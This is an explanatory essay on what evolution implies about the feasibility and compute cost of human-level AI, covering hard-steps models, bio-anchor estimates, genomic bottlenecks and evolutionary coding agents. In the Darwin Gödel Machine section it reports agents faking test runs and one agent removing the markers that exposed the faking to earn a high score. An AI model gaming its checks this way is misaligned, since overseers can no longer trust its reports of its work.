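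That shared inheritance matters because it may have depended on luck. The common ancestor of humans and octopuses already had neurons. Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once, although some biologists now suspect that comb jellies evolved theirs separately. If neurons were extremely unlikely to evolve, every animal that inherited them would still benefit, and the later evolution of intelligence would look easy. The ancestor may also have had some less visible advantage. Eyes, for example, have evolved many times, but all of them use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor of animals with eyes already had.

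There is another gap at the upper end, because no crow or octopus has reached human-level intelligence. Their brains may work in ways that can't be extended that far, just as a chess program can't be extended to run a household. But the absence of other species at our level doesn't show that the last stretch is hard, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Humans have taken over the role of dominant tool-user and driven many species to extinction.

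### Picking locks against the clock

The timing of evolution gives some evidence about the parts of intelligence's evolution that convergence can't inform us about. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983 that humans took roughly as long to evolve as the Earth stays habitable, to within a factor of about two. This is strange, because the speed of evolution depends on biology and the habitable period depends mostly on the Sun. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would probably have found ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and that we live on one of the rare planets where it evolved in time.

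On this view, our history includes one or more *hard steps*, evolutionary changes so unlikely that their expected waiting time exceeds the planet's habitable lifetime. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate such steps with an example from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has one hour to open five locks in a row by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear about the attempt only if all five open in time.

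Almost every attempt fails. In one of Hanson's examples of a rare success, the five locks took 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks are recognizable, but the other three took about equally long, although one of them normally takes a hundred times as long as another. A lock that usually takes a million years would show a similar time, because we hear only about attempts in which every lock opened within the hour.

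So if there are several hard steps, they should be spread fairly evenly over the time available, with a similar gap between the last step and the deadline. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the expected time of step *m* out of *n* on a planet that stays habitable for a time *T*:

expected time of step m = m·T/(n + 1)

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably stay habitable for roughly another 1.1 billion, so humans appeared about 80% of the way through this period. That matches the formula, which puts the last of four hard steps at 4/5 of the habitable period.

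The same model limits how many hard steps there can have been. The chance of getting through *n* of them grows as the *n*th power of the time available, so among planets that succeed, the share that have finished by time *t* is

(t/T)ⁿ

With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing as early as we did is 0.8⁷, or 21%. With a hundred, it is about two in ten billion, so human intelligence is very unlikely to have needed hundreds of hard steps. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees six million years ago. That is only about a thousandth of the habitable period, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred since then.

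This is useful to engineers, but it limits only the number of hard steps. It doesn't show how hard each one was, for the same reason that nobody can pick out the million-year lock. The timing fits a step that succeeds on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ as well as it fits one that succeeds on one planet in a hundred.

### Were there any hard steps?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether the evolution of intelligent life required unlikely events, or "hard steps". They consider the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it was unlikely.

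But an event can look unique when it isn't. The ancestor of plants and algae became able to photosynthesize over a billion years ago by taking in a bacterium that already could. Biologists long treated this as unique, until they recognized that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had taken in a different bacterium only about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that this had happened twice.

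A change can also be unique because the first lineage to make it stops others from repeating it. Early life filled the oceans with competitors and eventually the air with oxygen, and both would have made a second origin of life harder. Mills and colleagues apply this argument to humans as well. Many animals use tools, solve problems or learn from each other. Several other human-like species once existed, and our ancestors may have driven them to extinction.

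Mills and colleagues argue that the changes took so long because conditions on Earth had to become suitable first, not because the changes were unlikely. People can't settle permanently where there is much less than about 55% of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere did not stay above that level until 400 to 420 million years ago, when 91% of the Earth's history had passed. Humans may have appeared late because the Earth was unsuitable for them before then.

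Mills and colleagues say they have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model but have not refuted it. In *Life Without Hard Steps?* (2025), Hanson grants that any particular change might have had to wait for the right conditions. He objects that this doesn't explain why the great changes are spaced so evenly, or why the gaps between them are about as long as the time the Earth has left. The hard-steps model predicts both. He also thinks that only some very unlikely step can explain why the universe appears empty.

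The even spacing is suggestive but not decisive, because there are only five events and the gaps between them differ by a factor of two or three. Oxygen doesn't explain everything either, since a technological species could apparently have breathed for about 400 million years before one appeared.

Watson takes a position between the two. He agrees that some changes needed a very long time to take effect. Photosynthesis, for example, released oxygen for perhaps half a billion years before much of it built up in the air. If such delays add up to a time Δ, the last step is expected at

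(n·T + Δ)/(n + 1)

With delays of 1.5 billion years, the best fit drops from four hard steps to two or three. Watson's candidates for the hard steps are the origins of photosynthesis, complex cells and humans.

For AI, which steps were improbable matters more than how many there were. Engineers have electricity and don't need to reinvent photosynthesis or the cell, so it doesn't matter to them if those steps were improbable. But whatever the step to humans involved may be part of what they have to match. Watson counts that step among the improbable ones because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. This is a reasonable inference from how long it took, but he doesn't identify what made the step improbable. Mills and colleagues, by contrast, can point to precursors of most human abilities in other animals.

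Astronomers may be able to test part of this by looking for oxygen-rich atmospheres on old, Earth-like planets. These atmospheres should be common if there are no hard steps, and if Watson is right, we will almost certainly not find any. But finding them would show only that photosynthesis evolves easily. To learn whether the step to humans was easy, we would need to find signs of technology.

### From easy for evolution to easy for engineers

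Even if intelligence was easy for evolution to produce, it doesn't follow that it is easy for engineers. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, argues that evolution sets an upper limit on the difficulty. Engineers have theories, plans and foresight, and they have achieved supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which are hard for evolution. If engineers generally search better than evolution does, they should be well able to find anything evolution can.

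But as Shulman notes, evolution also has the advantages of huge populations, a great deal of time, and the ability to test every variant in the real world. Foresight might make up for these on some problems and not on others. Someone who holds the process claim believes that it doesn't for intelligence, and step 3 assumes they are wrong. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that this premise needs support from outside the evolutionary argument. They add that anyone who is confident enough in engineers' ingenuity doesn't need the argument, since such engineers could solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution.

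One way to avoid the premise is to have computers rerun evolution, which replaces a question about ingenuity with one about computing power. Another is to point out that engineers have examples of intelligence to work from, which evolution did not. They can study brains and train machines on what people have written. Nobody has worked out the brain's full design, but engineers who can examine a finished example don't have to repeat the luck that produced it.

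The same considerations weaken the sceptics' appeal to the four billion years that evolution took to produce intelligence. Much of the selection in that time acted on things like cell chemistry and the contest between parasites and immune systems, and if Mills and colleagues are right, a large part of the delay was due to a lack of oxygen. The length of our evolutionary history is therefore a poor measure of how hard intelligence is to produce, whether by evolution or by engineering.

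A record of engineers producing the abilities in question would support step 3. Moravec had little of that in the 1970s, when it was an achievement for a program to decide whether a screw was on the end of a shaft, so he had to argue from birds and octopuses. That record is now much longer, and it is more direct evidence of what engineers can do than the evolutionary history of any animal.

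## What would it cost to rerun evolution on computers?

Suppose the process claim is true, and only blind variation and selection can find human-level intelligence. Engineers with enough computing power could still find it by running variation and selection on a computer.

### Counting neurons

In an evolutionary algorithm, a computer keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one, and makes altered copies of the best. Thompson evolved his circuits this way. Scoring usually takes the most computation. To score a candidate brain, the computer has to let it develop, learn and act, so Shulman and Bostrom based their estimate on the number of neurons the computer would have to simulate. They left out everything that evolved before nervous systems.

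Shulman and Bostrom started with insects. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, and a fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons. A honeybee has nearly ten times as many, but most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand, so it is generous to treat them all as fruit flies:

10¹⁹ insects × 10⁵ neurons = 10²⁴ neurons

They then multiplied by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. Humans add almost nothing to this total, because before farming there were fewer than ten million people, who together had less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

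The cost of simulating a neuron depends on the level of detail. Computer scientists measure speed in FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations per second. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOPS. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the electric currents through the cell's membrane, needs 1.2 million, and models that divide each neuron into many compartments need 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that. Models that treat whole groups of neurons as units can be up to 1,000 times cheaper than the simple one, or about 1 FLOPS per neuron. Finally, to fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer has to run a billion times faster than life:

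lowest: 10²⁵ × 1 × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ FLOPS

highest: 10²⁵ × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 10⁴⁴ FLOPS

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper end is right, but the lower end is a thousand times too small given their own inputs. That lower figure would mean simulating a neuron with one operation every 17 minutes.

The correction strengthens Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that a century of hardware progress would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 managed 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. At that rate, a supercomputer would reach about 10³¹ FLOPS after a century. Their conclusion is therefore doubtful if the target is 10³¹ but clearly true if it is 10³⁴.

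### From neurons to training runs

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, which became one of the best-known forecasts of when AI would match people. Cotra used several "anchors", guesses from biology about how much computation it would take to train such a system. The largest was the evolution anchor, which adds up the work of every nervous system from the first animals with neurons to modern humans. According to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, Cotra assumed about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. At roughly 10,000 operations per second for each worm, over 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is

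10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

FLOP, without the final S, means a number of operations rather than a speed. 10^16 seconds is a little over 300 million years. Nervous systems are at least 560 million years old, so the true total could be about twice as large, a negligible difference on this scale.

Shulman and Bostrom's figures are speeds for a computer that runs for a year. Multiplying them by the number of seconds in a year, about 3.15 × 10⁷, gives total floating-point operations (FLOP), the unit companies use to describe the training of AI models. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing.

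| | Total FLOP | Multiple of the largest known run |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's training | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, lower end as printed | 3 × 10³⁸ | 600 billion |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion |
| Shulman and Bostrom, lower end recalculated | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 600 trillion |
| Shulman and Bostrom, upper end | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 6 × 10²⁴ |

After the correction, Shulman and Bostrom's lower end is only three times Cotra's figure. Both imply that all the world's nervous systems together perform about 10²⁵ operations per second. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because differences between the two estimates offset each other. The best-studied nematode has only 302 neurons, so Cotra's worms have far fewer neurons in total than Shulman and Bostrom's animals, but Cotra's estimate assigns about thirty times as many operations per second to each neuron. A more detailed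 model of the neuron would raise the result by a factor of up to 10¹⁰.

Companies rarely publish their training figures, so some runs may be larger than Grok 4's. But the size of a training run is no longer a reliable guide to which models are best. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points out that the company's strongest models may have used more, and guesses that an upcoming one will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would still be less than a sixty-trillionth of Cotra's total.

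The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a training run would reach Cotra's total in a little over twenty years. But according to Epoch AI, the cost of training has also grown 3.5-fold a year. Starting from $100 million today, the cost of a leading run would by then reach about 10¹⁹ dollars, or roughly 100,000 times what the world economy now produces in a year. So the growth in computation will stop long before then unless computing becomes far cheaper.

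### How Cotra's forecast fared

Cotra meant the evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ FLOP as an upper limit and combined it with lower anchors based on the human brain. The resulting forecast put human-level AI around the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that date no longer plausible and puts current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. It also gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ rather than Cotra's 10⁴¹.

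Cotra's main mistake was underestimating progress in algorithms. Relying mainly on a study of image classifiers, Cotra expected better training methods to make each operation about 30% more useful every year. The actual improvement was about 200% a year. Combined with the growth in computing power, this made effective computation grow 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold that Cotra's figures implied. Astral Codex Ten notes that Cotra admitted spending less time on this part of the model than on any other.

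The evolution anchor had little to do with the error. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecast hardly changes without it, using only the most plausible anchor based on the brain. The faster progress also hasn't much reduced the compute needed to rerun evolution, because the new methods are for training networks by gradient descent. Someone who holds the process claim can therefore accept everything that happened after 2020 and still say that nobody has tried the one method that works. But if they are right, human-level AI is a very long way off, and each new ability that comes from 10²⁶ FLOP of ordinary training makes their claim harder to believe.

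### The world outside the neurons

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that a rerun of evolution would have to simulate a complex environment as well as neurons, which could add many orders of magnitude to the computation. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to measure this effect but found it hard to make progress, so they collected other people's figures instead. Their table of criticisms includes an estimate of 10⁶⁰ FLOP for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. Another entry raises Cotra's total by as much as six orders of magnitude to account for the observation selection effect, since evolution may have succeeded on only one planet in a million.

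A simulated Earth is probably unnecessary. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning would do better than a copy of nature, which also rewards fast reflexes and good eyesight. Testing a candidate there might also take far fewer operations than simulating a whole life. This is plausible, but nobody knows how complex the environment has to be. If it is too simple, a population can master it without becoming generally intelligent.

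Physical robots, like Thompson's circuits, wouldn't need simulated physics, but the search couldn't run faster than real time. Thompson's search took weeks even with five-second trials, and a trial in which a robot grows up would take years.

Ahuja and Schmidt also tried to set an upper limit on the total using energy. They assume that all the sunlight reaching the Earth is converted to operations at the rate a human brain or body achieves. This gives 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the brain's rate and 2 × 10⁴⁰ using the body's, both slightly below Cotra's figure.

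These numbers look much too low for the method. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, enough to run 8.5 × 10¹⁵ brains at 20 watts each. If each brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, a common estimate, the total over Cotra's 10¹⁶ seconds is almost 10⁴⁷ operations. The total falls to 10⁴¹ only if about a millionth of the sunlight powers nervous systems. That may well be realistic, since plants capture little of the light and animals get little of what plants capture, but it is an extra assumption. Ahuja and Schmidt published their work as a draft, and their limit shouldn't count for much until someone has checked it.

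### How much of evolution's work was wasted?

All these totals are for rerunning evolution in full, including the parts that did nothing for intelligence. Evolution selects for whatever helps an organism leave descendants, and a cleverer animal often leaves fewer because a larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Much of selection also acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immunity.

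Evolution also searches inefficiently. The same lethal mutations keep arising, and the harm done by one mutation doesn't make similar ones any less likely to arise. A lineage can also get stuck with a design that no small change improves. An engineer would respond by loosening the selection for a while or setting a series of gradually harder tests.

The largest saving may come from gradients. Imagine a network with ten billion adjustable numbers, and change all of them slightly at random. About half of such changes make the network worse. The other half typically improve it about 100,000 times less than a step of the same size along the gradient, because almost all of a random step goes in directions that hardly matter. In general the disadvantage grows with the square root of the number of parameters:

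improvement from a random step ≈ improvement from a gradient step / √N

Calculating the gradient takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. But this calculation can't simply be applied to evolution. Evolution changes genomes, which are much smaller than brains and affect them indirectly, and no one knows a formula for how an animal's number of descendants depends on each letter of its DNA.

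Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, avoiding such waste could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Cutting Cotra's total by 5 orders leaves 10³⁶ FLOP, two billion times the compute of the largest known training run. Cutting the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range by 25 orders leaves 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than Grok 4's training used. So we can't tell from the evolutionary totals whether an efficient rerun is hopeless or already feasible.

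Improving on evolution's efficiency is hard because some of its apparent waste may have been useful. Anderson's work on neural reuse suggests that language came to rely on circuits that animals already used for planning movements. If so, selection for nimble limbs also contributed to language, though no observer could have predicted this at the time. An engineer who cut everything that seemed unrelated to reasoning might cut something that reasoning later needed.

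These savings also create a problem for the process claim. Each one replaces some blind variation with knowledge of what is likely to work, so a rerun made feasible this way may no longer be a rerun of evolution in the sense the claim requires.

### Where to start the rerun

*The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) describes a range of possible starting points. At one extreme, engineers specify only something like an artificial chemistry and wait for self-copying structures to appear. They can start later by supplying self-copying organisms and letting the rules of mutation and development evolve. In a standard evolutionary algorithm, they fix those rules too and evolve only the designs. In ordinary machine learning, at the other extreme, people choose the design and only the learning is automatic.

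An early start requires fewer assumptions that might be wrong, but more computation. It also makes success harder to recognize, since whatever evolved might not resemble any intelligence we know. Hannun suggests looking for the starting point that minimizes

complexity of the organism + time from there to human intelligence

and finds it at about the first large multicellular organisms. This is a helpful way to think about the problem, but the answer depends on how one weighs a unit of complexity against a billion years, and Hannun's complexity scores are personal judgements.

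Hannun wanted researchers to invest more in evolutionary methods, but conceded in 2021 that they had done little to improve the best machine learning systems. People had used them for decades to choose the layout and settings of neural networks, with mixed results, and manual design usually did better. One reason was that random changes to a complicated program nearly always break it.

### Letting a language model make the changes

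A language model trained on a lot of code can propose changes that are much more likely to work. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues described in 2025, uses this idea. The user supplies a starting program and a second program that scores the results. A language model is given some of the best versions so far and suggests edits. The computer then runs and scores the edited programs and adds the good ones to a database for use in later rounds.

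AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous general method, based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work, used 49. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers that recovers about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Both the evolutionary part of the system and the language model contribute to its performance. Results got worse when Novikov and colleagues switched off the evolutionary part, so that the model kept working from the original program, and also when they used a weaker language model.

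The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the method to the software that does the improving. Its name refers to a theoretical machine that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible to find for real software, so the Darwin version tests its changes instead. Each member of its population is a coding agent, which consists of a language model plus a program that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. One round goes like this:

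1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. A language model reads the records of tasks the parent failed and proposes a change to the agent's program, such as a better tool for editing files.
3. The parent makes the change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and automatic tests check its answers.
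5. If the new agent still works and can edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the initial agent. On Polyglot, which tests several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. All the improvement came from changes to the program around the language model, which stayed the same throughout.

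Keeping an archive of earlier agents helped the system improve. A version that built only on its latest agent made much less progress, and some ancestors of the best agent had scored worse than their own parents. The system also showed a familiar weakness of selection, which is that, as with Thompson's circuit, it favours only what the score measures. When Zhang and colleagues tried to reward agents for no longer pretending to have run tests, one agent got a high score by removing the markers that revealed the pretence.

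Eighty rounds is very few by evolutionary standards. Thompson needed thousands of generations to evolve a circuit that tells two tones apart. The new systems need so few because the language model has already learned which changes are worth trying, mostly by gradient descent on an enormous amount of human work, so only the selection resembles evolution. These systems are good evidence that evolutionary search is useful to engineers, but they don't support the claim that blind search is necessary.

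The 2025 scores also show that the ability comes mostly from the trained language model. Within a year, newer models using simple agent programs written by people had passed 50% on SWE-bench's standard set, so improving the model by ordinary means raised scores more than evolving the software around the old one.

### Searching without a target

Some researchers think that ordinary training will still miss something that only a more open search can find. The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that the steps towards a great discovery seldom look like the discovery itself, so a search that keeps only what looks closer to its goal will discard those steps. Vacuum tubes led to computers, for example, but nobody setting out to build a computer in the 19th century would have started by studying electric currents in a vacuum.

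*Abandoning Objectives* (2011) tested this with simulated robots in two mazes. One search rewarded robots for ending up close to the exit, and it mostly got stuck in dead ends near the exit. The other ignored the exit and rewarded robots for ending up somewhere earlier robots had not. On the harder maze, the first search succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts and the second in 39.

In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, turned ideas like these into a research programme. He proposed that engineers stop building the parts of an intelligent machine by hand and let algorithms search for three things at once: the design of the network, the way it learns, and the environments it learns in. The search for environments is the most unusual part. Natural evolution kept producing new problems as well as new solutions, because each species is part of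 the others' environment. A training set or benchmark stays the same, so a system that has mastered it has nothing more to learn from it.

A maze has only so many places to end up, so a search for new ones will eventually reach the exit, but a computer program can do endless new things, nearly all of them pointless. Hannun describes the same difficulty in simulated evolution, where researchers struggle to write a measure that picks out behaviour that is neither trivial nor random.

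Clune, Stanley and others proposed an answer in 2023, a system called OMNI. It uses a language model, which learned from human writing, to predict which new tasks people would find interesting, and trains on those. This keeps the search open-ended without filling it with trivial variations. Stanley and Clune may be right that the most capable systems will need open-ended search, but the version they have found workable relies on human judgements of what is interesting, and natural evolution had no such guidance.

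## What did evolution build into the brain, and can training supply it?

Rerunning evolution would be worth the effort only if evolution gives brains something that engineers can't supply more easily. Most of the instructions for building an animal's brain are in its DNA, so the size of the genome limits what evolution can supply.

### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record:

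3 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares this capacity with the size of a full wiring list. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, or some 10¹⁴ synapses in all. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is slightly more than 10¹¹. A list of where every synapse leads would therefore need

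10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if the whole genome described the brain. The multiple depends on the assumptions. *Lost in translation* assumes only one bit per synapse, which still makes the genome about 17,000 times too small.

Some animals don't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which neurons connect to which has 302², or 91,204, entries. Its genome holds about 200 million bits, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring.

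A large brain can also have a short description if its wiring is regular. The rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" could wire a brain of any size, although that brain probably wouldn't be intelligent. So the human genome can hold rules for growing connections and changing them with experience, but it can't hold an arbitrary list of 10¹⁴ connections. We can't tell from this size limit how much skill the rules encode.

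Zador thinks evolution built a great deal into the brain, because many animals can do difficult things at birth or soon after. A colt walks within hours, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. Natural selection favours such head starts. If one species performs at 98% of its adult level from birth and a rival starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, more of the first species will survive to breed. Learning is worth the delay when the inherited behaviour can't be specific enough. A fruit-eater can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are.

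On this view, training a network shouldn't be compared with raising a child, because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while training has to supply what evolution and childhood both provide. One image system that Zador mentions learned from over ten million questions with answers. To match that in a year, a child would have to ask a question about every three seconds, day and night. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for this training as "supervised learning".

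Zador also suspects that the genome's small size is an advantage, because it forces evolution to find general rules. As evidence that the genome could have been larger, he points to the marbled lungfish, whose genome is more than 40 times the size of ours. This is weak evidence, since most of the lungfish's extra DNA is repeated sequences. The idea that a size limit forces general rules is easier to test in artificial networks.

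### Squeezing a network through a bottleneck

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a paper Zador co-wrote, built such a test. They used a large network to do a task and a much smaller one as its genome. Every neuron in the large network had a label made of 0s and 1s, a rough stand-in for the molecules on a real neuron's surface. The genome network took the labels of two neurons and calculated how strong the connection between them should be. For a network that read handwritten digits, the procedure went like this:

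1. Start the large network with random connections and train it on 10,000 images.
2. Train the genome network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths from the labels.
3. Use the genome network to fill in all the connections of a new large network.
4. Train the new network on more images, and repeat the cycle 500 times.

The digit network had 636,010 adjustable numbers and its genome had 1,973, making the genome 322 times smaller. Shuvaev and colleagues then tested how well a large network generated directly from the genome performed with no training of its own. Guessing would score 10% on either task below.

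| Task | Compression | Score before any training | Score of an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

Shuffling the digit network's connections reduced its score to chance, so the genome had encoded how the connections were arranged and not just their typical strengths. In the video game BeamRider, untrained networks still played well when their connections were compressed about 3,500-fold.

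Compression sometimes improved behaviour. A simulated cheetah, rewarded for moving forward, often learned to slide along on its chin or its back. Cheetahs whose networks came from a genome about a fifth of the network's size ran normally from the first attempt. They also adapted much faster when the researchers made gravity 50% stronger, because they had no odd habits to unlearn.

These results make it easier to believe that a short genome can carry a complex skill, but they give less reason to think that it speeds up learning. In 2019 Zador hoped that a genomic bottleneck would lead to networks that learn rapidly. The networks that classified photographs started from a higher score but then improved at the ordinary rate. The inherited skill also didn't always transfer to new tasks. A genome from the photographs gave a large head start in reading house numbers, while one from handwritten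 digits slightly slowed learning to recognize clothes.

Inheritance in these experiments also differs from biological inheritance. Each genome absorbed what the previous network had learned, whereas a mouse can't write its experience into its DNA. Gradient descent alone trained both the large network and its genome. That counts somewhat against the process claim, since blind variation is evidently not the only way to fill a small genome with useful wiring rules. But the tasks were simple, and the highest compression was far below the 600,000-fold compression a human brain would need. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the smallest workable genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks may allow much more compression.

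### The genome as program code

If what evolution hands down is mostly a set of rules, perhaps people can write rules that do the same job. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argues that they can. He begins by splitting the usual comparison between AI and evolution into three ingredients:

1. People run an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, that searches for an inner one.
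2. The outer algorithm does the real design work, so people can't tell how the inner one operates.
3. The inner algorithm is intelligent by itself. It can work out new ideas while the outer one is switched off, just as people can answer a hard question without waiting for their descendants to evolve.

Byrnes expected human-level AI to lack at least one of these. He prefers to compare the genome to the program code that people write, learning during a lifetime to training, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained system. In this comparison, evolution's only counterpart is the programmers.

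His main reason is that automated search works best when a program is fast to run, so that a computer can test it millions of times, and too complicated for people to write. A program that recognizes trucks, for example, runs in a fraction of a second and depends on countless details of how trucks look. A learning algorithm has neither property. One run can take weeks on a supercomputer, so a search can't try many algorithms, and the algorithm itself rests on a few general principles, such as that large things consist of smaller things. People had written every well-known learning algorithm, leaving at most a few settings to automatic search.

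He adds that a program found by search is likely to run slowly. A trained network can sort a list only with the operations its designers gave it, mostly multiplying tables of numbers. A programmer who knew the system had to sort lists would use the computer's built-in ability to compare two numbers, which is far faster.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that people can write the brain's learning rules because the rules are short. Short rules may still be very hard to find. Thompson's tone detector took only 1,800 bits to describe, but no engineer would have drawn it. Still, Byrnes has the stronger case so far, because the learning algorithms that people have written turned out to be very powerful. Karpathy told Patel that he had written all the steps for building a simple version of ChatGPT in about 8,000 lines of code. At 40 characters a line, that is about a third of a megabyte,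 less than a two-thousandth of the genome's capacity. The code relies on much larger software libraries, which people also wrote, and it needs a huge amount of text to produce anything useful.

Byrnes made a similar point about GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. He thought it showed that a simple learning algorithm with a very simple goal could acquire a common-sense model of the world. He still doubted that larger models of the same kind would reach human level, because people revise what they know as they think and can build on each revision indefinitely. GPT-3's connection strengths stayed fixed while it answered, and it could take in only a limited amount of text at a time.

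For such a model to keep learning on its own, gradient descent would have to produce a second learning method that works inside the trained network. Byrnes couldn't see how to train one. Any learning exercise is easier for a network that already knows the answer, so training would tend to reward networks for knowing answers rather than for learning them. He called this probably the weakest step in that part of his argument and invited objections.

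Language models have since gone further in this direction than Byrnes expected. Patel describes models that try one approach to a mathematics problem, notice that it is wrong and start again, without any change to their connection strengths. By 2025 language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They can also write notes to files and read them later. So current systems have all three of Byrnes's ingredients to some extent. Gradient descent, the outer search, found the methods these models use, people only partly understand those methods, and the models apply them after that search has stopped. But Byrnes was right that this kind of learning is limited, because what a model works out in one conversation doesn't become part of the network unless someone trains it again.

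### Squirrels and zebras

In 2025 two well-known AI researchers disagreed about whether animals show that machines should learn everything from experience. One was Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. He also wrote "The Bitter Lesson", an influential essay on why general methods win in AI. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he argued that language models start in the wrong place. In his view, an intelligent agent has a goal, acts, sees what happens and adjusts throughout its life. A language model learns what a person would say, and Sutton thinks this only mimics beings that have a model of the world, without giving the system one of its own. If a conversation takes an unexpected turn, the language model doesn't change as a result.

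Sutton sees no sign that animals learn from examples of correct behaviour. "Squirrels don't go to school," he said, and he thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel objected that people learn a lot by imitation. He argued that nobody could work out from scratch how to hunt seals in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed about seal hunting but considers imitation a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals.

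Karpathy (2025) replied a few days later in *Animals vs Ghosts*. He agrees that nobody trains animals by supplying the correct action at every step, but he doubts both of the usual examples of learning from nothing. One is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go without seeing any human games and beat an earlier program that had started from them. He answers that Go is a simple, closed world compared with reality. The other example is animals, but he thinks evolution has already built much of their ability into their brains.

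A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't do this if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learner does. AI systems also need a good starting point for their billions of adjustable numbers. Rerunning evolution to find one is impractical, so developers first pretrain on human text, which Andrej Karpathy calls "crappy evolution", and then use reinforcement learning.

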